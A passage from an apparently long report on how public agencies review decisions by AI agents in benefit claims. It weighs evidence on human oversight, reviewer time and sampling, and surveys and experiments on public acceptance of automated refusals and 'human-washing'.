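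*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that studies conflict on whether explanations reduce overreliance, but cites several in which people judged advice better once they knew how uncertain the system was. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to food benefits, mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. That condition is hard to meet in practice, since caseworkers often ask a chatbot because they do not know the answer.

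### Green's argument against relying on human review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. He argues that governments have assumed, without testing it, that people can do what these policies ask, and that they mostly cannot. He concludes that the requirement does harm by making a flawed system look safe. An agency can adopt the system by promising that an official will catch its mistakes, and when the official misses one, the agency and the supplier can blame the official.

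Green would replace this with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human review works. The public would then review and approve that justification. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since most laws that grant a right to human review assume the reviewer will find the error.

Defenders of human review can reply that it works when officials have time, independent information and the power to depart from the machine's answer. The evidence is strongest for independent information. *Confirmation bias* also reanalysed earlier experiments with more favourable results, and concluded that reviewers had probably done well because they had information the model lacked. Auditors of American food benefits gather such information by interviewing recipients again and collecting new evidence, which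 can reveal a job that the recipient never reported (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). An official who reads only the file and the agent's draft would probably miss it.

There is less evidence on time. Chohlas-Wood cites an American state where experienced caseworkers needed under five minutes to check a household's income, and about seven and a half for a broader check. The state projected that reviewing selected cases before payment would cut its payment error rate by about a quarter. That projection concerns figures that a reviewer can compare with a payslip. Deciding whether a bereavement excuses a late claim may take longer, particularly if the reviewer has to telephone the applicant. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have little time in practice, according to a summary by his department, the Ford School (2025).

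The reply leaves out that officials with the power to depart may decide similar cases differently. Few officials have more of this power than disability judges, whom federal law exempts from performance ratings so that their agency cannot pressure them. Yet the gap between strict and lenient disability judges is 46 points. A reviewer who may overrule an AI agent will sometimes correct a mistake and sometimes replace a consistent answer with a personal one. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 100 bereaved applicants in the same way. If reviewers who differ as much as those judges handle the files, some applicants will win and others will lose solely because of who read their file.

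The conditions in the reply are therefore the right ones, but Green is right that requiring a reviewer does not create them. An authority can check whether they exist by placing files with known errors among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers find. For a sign-off procedure like Nevada's, this test would give a result within weeks. If reviewers find 80% of the planted errors, their sign-off is some evidence that a decision is sound, but if they find only 10%, the authority should not count review as a safeguard.

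### Overseeing agents with fewer staff

AI agents need more supervision than older software, and the bodies adopting them are poorly equipped to provide it. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from six German agencies. Oversight there consisted mostly of approvals by separate data protection or security units at particular moments, such as the start of a project or the use of a new kind of data. Hardly anyone treated oversight as continuing after approval. Only one of the six officials mentioned an AI-specific body with formal authority.

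An agent that acts thousands of times a week does not fit this pattern. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the supervision has to move to the departments whose work the agent takes over, with some central control. But the officials they interviewed said staff there had heavy workloads and limited digital skills, and saw oversight of imperfect tools as a burden. The study is small, and its participants came from an AI course that one of the researchers coordinated, so they probably knew more about AI than most of their colleagues.

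Designers can at least decide when the agent must stop. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes checkpoints from escalation. At a checkpoint, the agent always pauses for an official, such as before sending a refusal. With escalation, the agent pauses only when it classifies a case as ambiguous or beyond its limits. Escalation saves far more staff time, but it depends on the agent detecting cases it can't handle, which Estonia's forest permit software could not do. It seems safer to put checkpoints at the decisions that could hurt someone most and use escalation for the rest.

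Some officials doubt that there will be enough people even for this. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference on 21 October 2026 that staffing and contract cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable". "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted agents to do the work and report back, but with minimal privileges, a sound system for managing risk and continuous monitoring. An adviser at the US border agency supported keeping humans in the loop.

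Rojas was talking about IT and security, so his remark is not evidence that the department has stopped reviewing decisions about people. But his reasoning could easily extend to those decisions. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) argues that public agencies are adopting language models for the same reason they adopted earlier algorithms, to do more with fewer resources.

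### Five reviewers and 10,000 decisions

A hypothetical office shows how limited review time can be. An agent makes 10,000 decisions a week, and five reviewers each spend 30 hours a week on files. If a proper review takes ten minutes, they can review 900 files a week, or 9% of the total. Properly reviewing every file would take 56 reviewers. If the law requires a signature on every decision, the five reviewers have an average of 54 seconds for each.

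Suppose the agent gets 500 of the 10,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of errors when spending ten minutes on each file but only 10% when spending 54 seconds. Suppose also that a risk score or some other method can select a group of files in which one in six contains an error.

| How the office uses its reviewers | Files reviewed | Errors in those files | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
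| Signs every decision | 10,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Reads a random sample | 900 | 45 | 36 |
| Reads selected files | 900 | 150 | 120 |
| Reads 600 selected and 300 random files | 900 | About 115 | About 92 |

Signing everything corrects slightly more errors than reviewing a random sample, but this result depends on a guess that a glance catches 10% of errors. If the rate is below 7.2%, the sample corrects more, and if it is above 24%, signing everything corrects more than even reviewing the selected files. The office could measure its actual rate by planting errors in the files.

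A random sample has a different advantage, because it lets the office estimate the error rate across all decisions. If reviewers find 36 errors in 900 files, the office can allow for the errors they miss and estimate that about 5% of all decisions are wrong, give or take 1.6 percentage points. If an update to the model doubled the errors, the count would rise to about 72. The office can then look for a common cause. If a dozen of the errors involve travel allowances, it can correct the instruction and reopen every file with a travel allowance, including those outside the sample.

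Rare faults are harder to find by random sampling. If a fault affects ten applicants a week, there is a 39% chance that the week's sample includes none of them, but only about a 2% chance that this happens four weeks in a row. Selected files yield more corrections, but if the selection method misses the same faults as the agent, the office will never learn of them. This is a good reason to keep some of the review random.

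Sampling also does not help applicants whose files are not picked. If 1,500 of the 10,000 decisions are refusals, reading all of them would take more than eight reviewers. But if only 600 of those refusals depend on a judgment predicate such as good cause, five reviewers could read all 600 and still check 300 other files at random. The remaining refusals would rest on fixed rules, and those applicants could dispute on appeal the facts or whether the code applies the law correctly. This seems the best use of five reviewers, provided that the conditions are classified correctly.

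Agencies need to protect even modest review programmes from the pressure to clear backlogs. America's Social Security Administration began reviewing random samples of approved disability appeals in 2011. Its officials say these reviews helped narrow the estimated gap between strict and lenient judges, which fell from 50 points in 2007 to 45 in 2015, although GAO could not establish that the fall was statistically significant. In 2016 the agency cut back two of its five kinds of quality review because it needed the staff to decide claims faster.

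AI could help reviewers catch more errors in the same amount of time. Chohlas-Wood simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, where states whose payment error rate reaches 6% will have to pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027. One method uses a statistical model to rank whole cases by risk. Another uses a language model to read every file and flag specific discrepancies, such as wages that do not match a payslip. In the combined method, reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search unflagged cases. In the simulation, the combination brought 26 of 27 states and districts below 6%, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. At the median, risk scores alone took about seven times as much reviewer time as the combination.

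These savings depend on assumptions that nobody has tested in a working office. The simulated AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a file, and 80% of its flags are correct. When a flag is correct, reviewers spend five minutes on it and fix the error 80% of the time. An ordinary check of one part of a case takes them ten minutes and succeeds half the time. Reviewers lose time on false flags but never change a correct payment because of one, so the simulation leaves out overreliance. The payment error rate also covers only households that receive benefits, so an agency that used that rate alone to direct its reviewers would have no reason to reopen a wrongful refusal.

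## Surveys and experiments on what the public accepts

A reviewer who signs each file after 54 seconds may catch few errors, but her signature could still change how applicants see the decision. Researchers mostly study such reactions with vignette experiments, in which people read a short invented story and rate the decision in it. The researchers randomly vary a detail, such as whether an official or a machine decided, and keep the rest the same. If two large groups read that the city refused Ana's claim, and only the decision-maker differs, any sizeable difference between their average ratings must come from the decision-maker.

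*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two such experiments, on American samples of 1,710 and 5,086 people. Participants read about a man named John Smith, and the decision always goes against him. In the first experiment, he is refused a $2,500 refund for a camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The second used only the bail story. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether outsiders could follow the reasoning. Each participant read one version and rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

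### The machine, the hearing and the lost case

| Change in the story | Effect on fairness rating, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Reasoning that outsiders can follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

Because John loses in every version, the loss cannot explain these differences. People objected separately to the machine and to the lack of a hearing. A hearing helped about as much when John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words as when he spoke to a judge. In the second experiment, an algorithm that offered both a hearing and understandable reasoning scored about the same as a judge who offered neither.

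Participants objected fairly mildly to the algorithm. Even when it denied John bail without a hearing, its average rating was about 4.1, slightly above the midpoint of the scale. The effect of a hearing may be larger than the table shows, because about one in five participants misremembered whether John had one.

Chen and colleagues also asked what participants believed about the decision-maker. Doubts about accuracy accounted for an estimated 29% of the gap in fairness ratings between the human and the algorithm, doubts about thoroughness for 27%, and the feeling that John had no voice for only 2%. The story had described both decision-makers as highly accurate, so many participants evidently did not believe this of the algorithm. Publishing good accuracy figures might therefore narrow the gap. But the percentages assume that no unmeasured attitude shaped both the beliefs and the ratings,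 which nobody can verify.

Because the experiment keeps the outcome fixed, it cannot show how much losing itself matters. According to procedural justice research, which the psychologist Tom Tyler made prominent, people accept even unfavourable decisions if the process was fair. Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, cite later work on courts that challenges this view, since people who disagree with a ruling tend to think less of the court. An experiment comparing all three objections would have to vary the outcome, the decision-maker and the hearing.

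People who lose a decision respond to more than the result. In an experiment reported in *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026), all 181 participants faced policy decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored a display of other people's experiences rated the decisions as more legitimate. However, losing a vote on policy is less disappointing than losing one's own benefits.

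### What the refusal letter says

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested the wording of official letters on 4,250 people in Germany. Participants read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a daycare place, and a student who applied for a master's programme. The letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated, and it gave one of five kinds of explanation. The daycare letter, for example, could give no reason, cite only "applicable regulations", state the general criteria, say that the chosen centres were full, or say that centres further away would have had a place.

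The table shows how much fairness differs from that of a human decision without reasons, on a seven-point scale. The figures are calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| Explanation in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| Empty phrase | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| Cause in this case | +0.82 | +0.64 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |

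Giving specific reasons reduced the gap between official and machine to about a third of its original size. An automated letter that named the cause also scored about a quarter of a point higher than an official's signed letter with an empty phrase. This supports Caputo's point that the realistic alternative to a machine is often a form letter. An office that sends such letters could gain more by rewriting them than by keeping a human decision-maker.

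However, empty phrases also raised the ratings. In the university case, an official's empty phrase scored as well as a specific reason. Participants could not check any of the reasons, so a specific but false one would presumably have scored just as well.

### How much judgment the task needs and what is at stake

Chen and colleagues found that the penalty people gave an algorithm, compared with a human, was not significantly different for a prison sentence than for a smudged camera lens. It should be larger for the prison sentence if people want humans to make the judgments and machines to apply the rules. However, their first experiment was too small to settle the matter. The extra penalty for an algorithm that passes sentence was 0.2 points, with a margin of error from 0.65 points of extra penalty to 0.25 points in the algorithm's favour.

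British evidence gives even less support to the idea that discretion belongs with officials. Laszlo Horvath and colleagues varied the features of AI systems that process public permits. According to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, more human input raised acceptance, but cost and accuracy mattered more. People favoured AI where officials seemed to have too much discretion, and they may well have been thinking of biased officials.

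Race could matter here for the same reason. *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making* (Miller and Keiser 2021) starts from the theory that citizens view a service more favourably when its staff share their background. The experiment used a mock news story in which a city chooses between humans and machines to deal with drivers who run red lights. Henning and Langenbach list it among the studies in which people sometimes preferred automation to a human. Catching a car at a red light is close to applying a fixed rule, so the result is little evidence of how people would react to a machine that decides whether someone had good cause.

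Higher stakes seem to make people more critical of any decision-maker. Waldman and Martin had 599 American online workers each rate 30 short stories on a scale from −100 to 100. Decisions about health services scored lower than decisions about which potholes to fix, by 13.3 points when a computer program made both and by 12.0 points when a human did. For parole decisions, the drops were 13.6 and 9.8 points. Waldman and Martin conclude that algorithms lose legitimacy as decisions become more important, but most of the drop also occurred when humans made the decisions.

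Public acceptance may depend more on a decision's purpose and political weight. Raviv's *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?* (2025) found in a national US survey that people accept algorithms more readily in decisions designed to assist. In Britain, Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen (2024) found that people accepted AI more for less ideologically charged subjects. Both findings are consistent with a statute that lets a machine grant emergency support but leaves refusals to officials.

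### A human who barely looks

The most important recent result comes from *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), in which 7,651 people rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. The mixed procedure eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the human did very little reviewing. It closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. NJB's seminar announcement of the same title adds that the gap was smaller among Black participants than among white ones.

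In Waldman and Martin's study, mentioning a human overseer raised a program's legitimacy rating about as much as 32 fewer wrong decisions in every 100 would have. Participants read stories that gave an error rate between 10% and 50%, and each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the rating by 10.8 points. Stating that the organisation hires a professional to oversee the decision raised the rating by 34.1 points, compared with a program that nobody oversaw or announced, although nothing in the story suggested that the overseer corrected any errors. The participants were not a representative sample, so the exact size of these effects would probably differ in the wider population.

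People may respond differently when they use a system in person. In *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) had 43 people use a self-service kiosk that a researcher secretly controlled. According to a summary of the same title by the vendor OwnYourAI, neither the stakes nor the mix of human and AI had a significant effect on ratings, but participants said in interviews that they valued meaningful human involvement. A study of 43 people could easily miss a half-point difference in ratings.

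### What people on benefits think

People who read about John Smith's case lose nothing themselves if it goes badly. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) comes closer to testing real applicants, because many of its 3,249 American and British participants were on benefits. Participants chose between a human decision after a longer wait, such as eight weeks, and a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of wrongful refusal. The public as a whole accepted small losses of accuracy in return for speed, but claimants were less willing to accept the AI.

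Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to make this trade, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), telling people they could appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly. Many British participants preferred a human caseworker even if the AI was equally fast and accurate.

An opinion poll can easily hide the difference between claimants' and non-claimants' views. About a fifth of the American sample received benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of non-claimants and 40% of claimants accept AI decisions. The poll would report 56% support, although most of the people affected by the decisions oppose them. A city that wants to know whether the public accepts an agent judging late claims should ask people who have applied for support.

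Even claimants' answers depend on what a survey brings to mind. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), information about the benefits of AI in routine tasks raised trust in government. When the researchers instead pointed out risks of delegating to AI, between 65.6% and 70.5% of respondents wanted less of it. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that American consumers preferred an algorithm in a range of scenarios, mainly because of cost, speed and accuracy. Question order also matters. In a hiring experiment described in the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, people judged human recruiters more harshly if they had considered AI first. Ratings from 2020 may therefore be a poor guide to 2026, when almost everyone can imagine an AI doing the job.

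### Fixed code or a model that gives reasons

No published experiment seems to compare fixed code with a language model that writes reasons for its decisions. Henning and Langenbach deliberately tested automation in general, and Waldman and Martin referred only to "a computer program", so participants in both studies may have pictured anything from a spreadsheet to a chatbot.

The closest evidence comes from the 2022 bail experiment by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia. An algorithm that followed a flowchart others could repeat, roughly as fixed code does, scored about 0.26 points higher than one whose reasoning was too complex to describe. But the defendant never learned how the flowchart applied to him, whereas an AI agent would send him a letter about his case. The German results suggest that such a letter would make the agent considerably more acceptable.

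A simple, direct test would show everyone the same refusal of Ana's claim, with the same reason, but vary whether the letter attributed it to a fixed program, an AI model that had read her account of her father's death, or an official. Until somebody runs this test, nobody can safely infer from these studies that the public would accept an agent's judgment of good cause.

### Acceptance without rightfulness

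Critics can object that these findings have no bearing on whether an authority has the right to decide by machine, and the data support them. Ratings rose even when the explanation was an empty phrase or the human overseer corrected nothing. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a badly flawed algorithm look legitimate. Green has the same worry about human review, and these findings are evidence that the public would accept such oversight.

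The usual reply is that acceptance has practical effects. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia point to research showing that people obey the law partly because they consider it fair. A benefits office depends on such cooperation when it asks people to repay money or report a new job. The Max Planck Society reports that the more people resent AI in welfare decisions, the less they trust the governments that use it. This is a good reason to care how decisions look, but the research on obedience mostly concerns human authorities, and these experiments recorded what people said about a decision, not whether anyone repaid a debt or filed an appeal.

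Appeals complicate the reply further, because an authority also learns of its mistakes from appeals. In the earlier example of the Austrian draft, 50 of 200 wrongly refused applicants object and get their money. If a signature on the letter persuaded 20 of those 50 that someone had considered their case, and they therefore did not object, 170 wrong refusals would stand instead of 150. The office would receive fewer complaints and would probably count that as a success.

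An authority could find out which effect its letters have by randomly sending refused applicants one of two lawful versions, having officials recheck a random sample from each group, and counting how many of the wrongly refused people appealed. A version that mainly discourages hopeless appeals saves applicants and officials time. If it also discourages people who would have won, the authority should stop using it, even if readers say it is fair.
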